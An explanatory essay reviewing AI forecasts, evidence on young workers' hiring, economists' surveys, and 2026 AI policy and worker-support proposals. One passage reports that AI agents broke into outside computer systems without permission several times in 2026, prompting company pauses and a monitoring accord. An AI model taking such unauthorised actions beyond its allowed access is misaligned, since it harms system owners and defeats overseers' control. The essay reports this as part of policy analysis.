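*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small tracking site AI Forecast Ledger, lists three more misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions,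 and people who want attention have a reason to exaggerate, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

The *AI 2027* scenario is a better test because it contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the measurable items was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that speed, a development the scenario put a year away takes about 16 months. That error is much smaller than expecting in 2024 that AI would need thirty years to solve a famous problem.

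Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such comparisons still make the fast forecasts look more accurate than they are. Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work can seldom be marked that way. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or the trend in test results implied.

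Naam and Todd can both be mostly right, because AI may improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check and slowly at everything else. AI revenue is harder to reconcile with Naam's account, because companies probably wouldn't pay $100 billion a year for AI that only does well on tests, although some may be paying for what they hope it will do later.

### Young workers

The writer Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but finds the lack of disruption all the more puzzling. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asks in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. Many people have made predictions about employment. In May 2025, for example, Amodei said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

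The best-known evidence that something has begun to happen comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026 with data up to June. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name* (2026), the main result works out as follows:

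1. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations.
2. It grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths.
3. So for every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 and the others had 110.
4. 89 is 19% less than 110, which is the gap reported in the paper.

The 19% gap among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer beginners. Young people in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs, and older workers showed no comparable gap. On the same measure, the gap had been about 15% in July 2025, according to Huxiu, a Chinese news site.

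Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks by half when they compare people with similar education, and is then only weakly significant. Young people in exposed occupations are more likely to be graduates, so a weak job market for graduates, whatever its cause, would produce some of the same pattern. Part of the gap also opened before chatbots were in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

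Statistics Canada looked for a similar effect and mostly did not find one. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* gives hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 in the six months before ChatGPT's release and in the six months before August 2026. The rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. The rate for coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% during the pandemic, when firms may have hired too many people.

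The Canadian age group is much wider, so a drop among recent graduates could disappear in the average. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows an effect close to what Amodei predicted. However, his five-year prediction runs until 2030, and the American gap has appeared in entry-level office work. AI may already be making it harder for some young Americans to start a career, but it appears that nobody has yet separated its effect from everything else that happened after the pandemic.

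Few experts expect junior hiring to recover. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2019 and 2023, and now make up about 7%. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the share to be only 7.8% at the end of 2040, while superforecasters expected 10%. Some respondents blamed the decline on AI and others on the wider economy.

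### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) reports a survey of five groups on what AI would do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey covered 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records, according to beSpacific's piece of the same title. The median person in every group expected AI to advance a great deal by 2030 but the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with the figure of about 2% that official and private forecasters typically expect.

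The economists also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists their answers.

| United States, rapid scenario | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

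The 6% unemployment rate understates the damage because it counts only jobless people who are looking for work. Most of the damage appears in the row above, which reflects people who give up looking or retire. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* attributes about half of the fall in that row to AI, equal to around 10 million lost jobs, and the rest to other causes.

Forecasts vary widely around the median. For labour force participation in 2050, HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives a 10th percentile of 45.5% and a 90th percentile of 61%. Most adults would be outside the labour force at the lower figure, while participation would have hardly changed at the higher one, even though AI had surpassed people at most tasks. The surveyed economists disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it would arrive,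 so better forecasts of capability would settle only a small part of the argument.

As in the 1960s, it seems easier to say who is vulnerable than how many will be hurt or when. Most economists in the survey expected employment of clerks and customer service staff to fall by 2030. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations on exposure to AI and on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average means to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, were both highly exposed and poorly placed to find other work.

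### Who believes the forecasts

The public expects AI to matter but is less optimistic about it than experts are. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. About two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The Greek news site Newmoney reports a Pew Research Center finding that 73% of people under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up 12 percentage points in two years.

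Some experts also doubt that people are ready. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 technology experts to answer questions, and 386 did, fewer than one in ten. Of these, 82% thought AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. When asked how resilient people would be to that change, 45% said "a little" or "not at all", and about half said somewhat or very. Anderson and Rainie describe the exercise as non-scientific. Because so few replied, and worried experts may have been keener to answer, the results are better evidence of what concerns some experts than of how common those concerns are.

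Officials' statements and the documents they sign are a rougher guide than a survey, but they suggest that many officials accept the forecasts of AI capability and reject the conclusion that new laws are needed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The same day, he praised AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

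*AI puts a quarter of Israeli jobs at risk* (Benson, 2026) reports that Israel's Ministry of Labor has identified 50 to 60 threatened occupations, which account for roughly a quarter of the country's jobs. The ministry expects demand for these workers to fall and their wages to grow more slowly. It does not predict mass unemployment, because employers who save money on coding can spend it on other work. The ministry's study also matches each threatened occupation with growing ones that need similar skills, which makes it closer to practical preparation than most forecasts. However, its main measure of exposure comes from researchers at OpenAI, which sells the technology.

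### Laws, promises and postponements

Some early government measures on AI were later cancelled or delayed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The European Union passed a comprehensive AI Act in 2024 but has since delayed some of its main requirements.

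| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses of AI, and duties for makers of general-purpose models | In force since February and August 2025 | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Yes, once they apply |
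| California's law on the most advanced models | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's law on the most advanced models | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes |
| White House accord with six companies | Signed in September 2026, with first deadlines on 31 December | No |
| US-China dialogue and alert channel | Agreed in September 2026 | No |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for some delay, but as a result the rules closest to the employment question, on software that helps decide whom to hire, are still not in force. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but not to get permission before releasing a model. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so even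 the state laws in force are not entirely secure.

During 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems without permission several times, and these incidents changed policy more than any forecast had. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier work. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, saying it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The pauses show that a company can stop when it is alarmed enough, but the companies themselves decided when to stop and when to start again.

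The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several AI companies, and the White House called their leaders to a meeting. Executives signed a one-page accord there on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts describe its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, so that they do not hack other systems or help with biological or chemical threats.
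2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor checks this independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and does not cover the rest of the industry. It also had no deadlines for two months, until officials met the companies on 3 December and set some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. On the fourth layer, they will only "aim to" have a board committee meet by that second date. The deadlines are an improvement because reporters can now check whether a company has kept its word. The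 trade commission can also act against firms that deceive the public, so a company that announced an audit but never held one might still face a penalty.

Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Their other tasks include working out how existing liability law applies to AI companies.

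There is less to show for cooperation between governments. The White House said in September that the United States and China would begin formal talks on AI by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

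When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged cooperation on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that new American restrictions on AI chip sales were adding to the friction. An alert channel could still be valuable because it requires neither country to slow down or reveal how its models work, though it would help only after something had gone wrong.

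### Support for displaced workers

The United States has no large programme for people who lose work because of AI. They can use the same help as other unemployed people, mainly unemployment insurance, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states, and modest federal funds for training. A separate programme offered longer support to people who lost jobs to imports, but it stopped accepting new groups of workers after Congress let it lapse in 2022.

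This help is a poor match for the evidence. If AI is hurting young people, it is mostly because employers are not hiring them, and someone who has never had a job generally cannot claim unemployment insurance.

A task force organised by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, and the chip maker Nvidia addressed this in a report that it was due to present on 3 December. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) lists some of its 19 recommendations, which it wants governments, employers and others to adopt within 12 to 24 months:

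- paid residencies for people entering an occupation
- changes to unemployment insurance, and special assistance for people displaced by AI
- savings accounts for training that workers keep when they change jobs
- help with moving to another area
- a partnership to collect better data on AI and employment, run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics

None of these proposals is law or has confirmed government funding. The report also proposes an AI Prosperity Fund to pay for training and transitions, but gives no amount and does not specify whether the AI industry, existing programmes or new taxes would fund it. The list also includes subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, which is unsurprising because Nvidia gains when more people use AI. Nvidia's interest does not make the other proposals worse. The data partnership would be cheap compared with income support and would help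 settle the dispute over young workers.

Economists tend to favour retraining. According to Wladawsky-Berger, it came first among the six policies that Karger and colleagues asked about. But retraining depends on knowing which jobs will exist in a few years. Programmes that let people decide for themselves as vacancies appear are probably the safest choices. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* similarly argues for targeted policies that governments can adapt, because AI's effects will be uneven.

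### The case that preparation is inadequate

A *Financial Times* column reprinted in *The Irish Times* accepts that people have good reason to doubt the speed and scale of AI's effects, but concludes that "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency." Even Anthropic has written that slowing development would probably be good if it were possible, and no company can slow down alone while others race ahead. The column therefore argues that governments should test new AI before release, as they do medicines, and make owners, managers and officials liable for damage it causes. It also argues for sharing out much of the extra wealth.

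The argument is strongest where a late response cannot repair the harm, as with an AI-assisted biological attack or a lasting concentration of political power. The comparison with medicines is less exact, because a regulator tests a drug against one illness, while people use a general model for almost anything. A test could therefore cover only a short list of dangerous abilities. The column also says that testing and liability should apply globally, which Trump has rejected.

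On jobs, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for withholding policies that would help workers today. A state that repairs its unemployment insurance will have a better system in the next recession even if AI displaces nobody. The logic is sound, but it applies only to policies that would be worth their cost without AI, and advocates of almost any policy can claim that theirs would be.

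### The case against acting early

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity mean very little, and that governments risk acting on them. They contrast these estimates, which they consider guesses expressed as percentages, with weather forecasts, which come from a method that people have tested many times. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes the public an explanation of its policies, especially costly ones.

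They do not oppose forecasting, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Their objection is a good reason not to base a ban on someone's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction. It is a weaker argument against incident reports or outside audits, which cost little and which the events of 2026 already justify without any such estimate.

Others expect regulation to protect established companies. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has given much the same warning as Marc Andreessen about companies that lobby for regulation to keep out competitors. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by exempting small developers, as California largely did. The technology policy writer Adam Thierer trusts people to adapt, and told Anderson and Rainie that the AI transition "will be our finest moment". People did adapt to most of the earlier machines,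 but some, like the handloom weavers, never recovered what they had lost.

Hinton's advice about radiologists is a more specific example of the risk of acting too soon. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, who take many years to train. RAND fears that electricity grids, emergency services and health care could face similar shortages if employers or students assume automation is about to arrive. It cites the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when 24 million Americans lost their jobs and states had to call retired programmers back to work because state unemployment systems ran on COBOL, an old computer language few younger people had learned.

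RAND proposes a reserve of trained people for essential services, with funded training places, regular recertification and practice drills. The reserve would be useful if AI proved less capable than promised, or if it worked well but was later hacked, though it would look like a waste of money in ordinary years.
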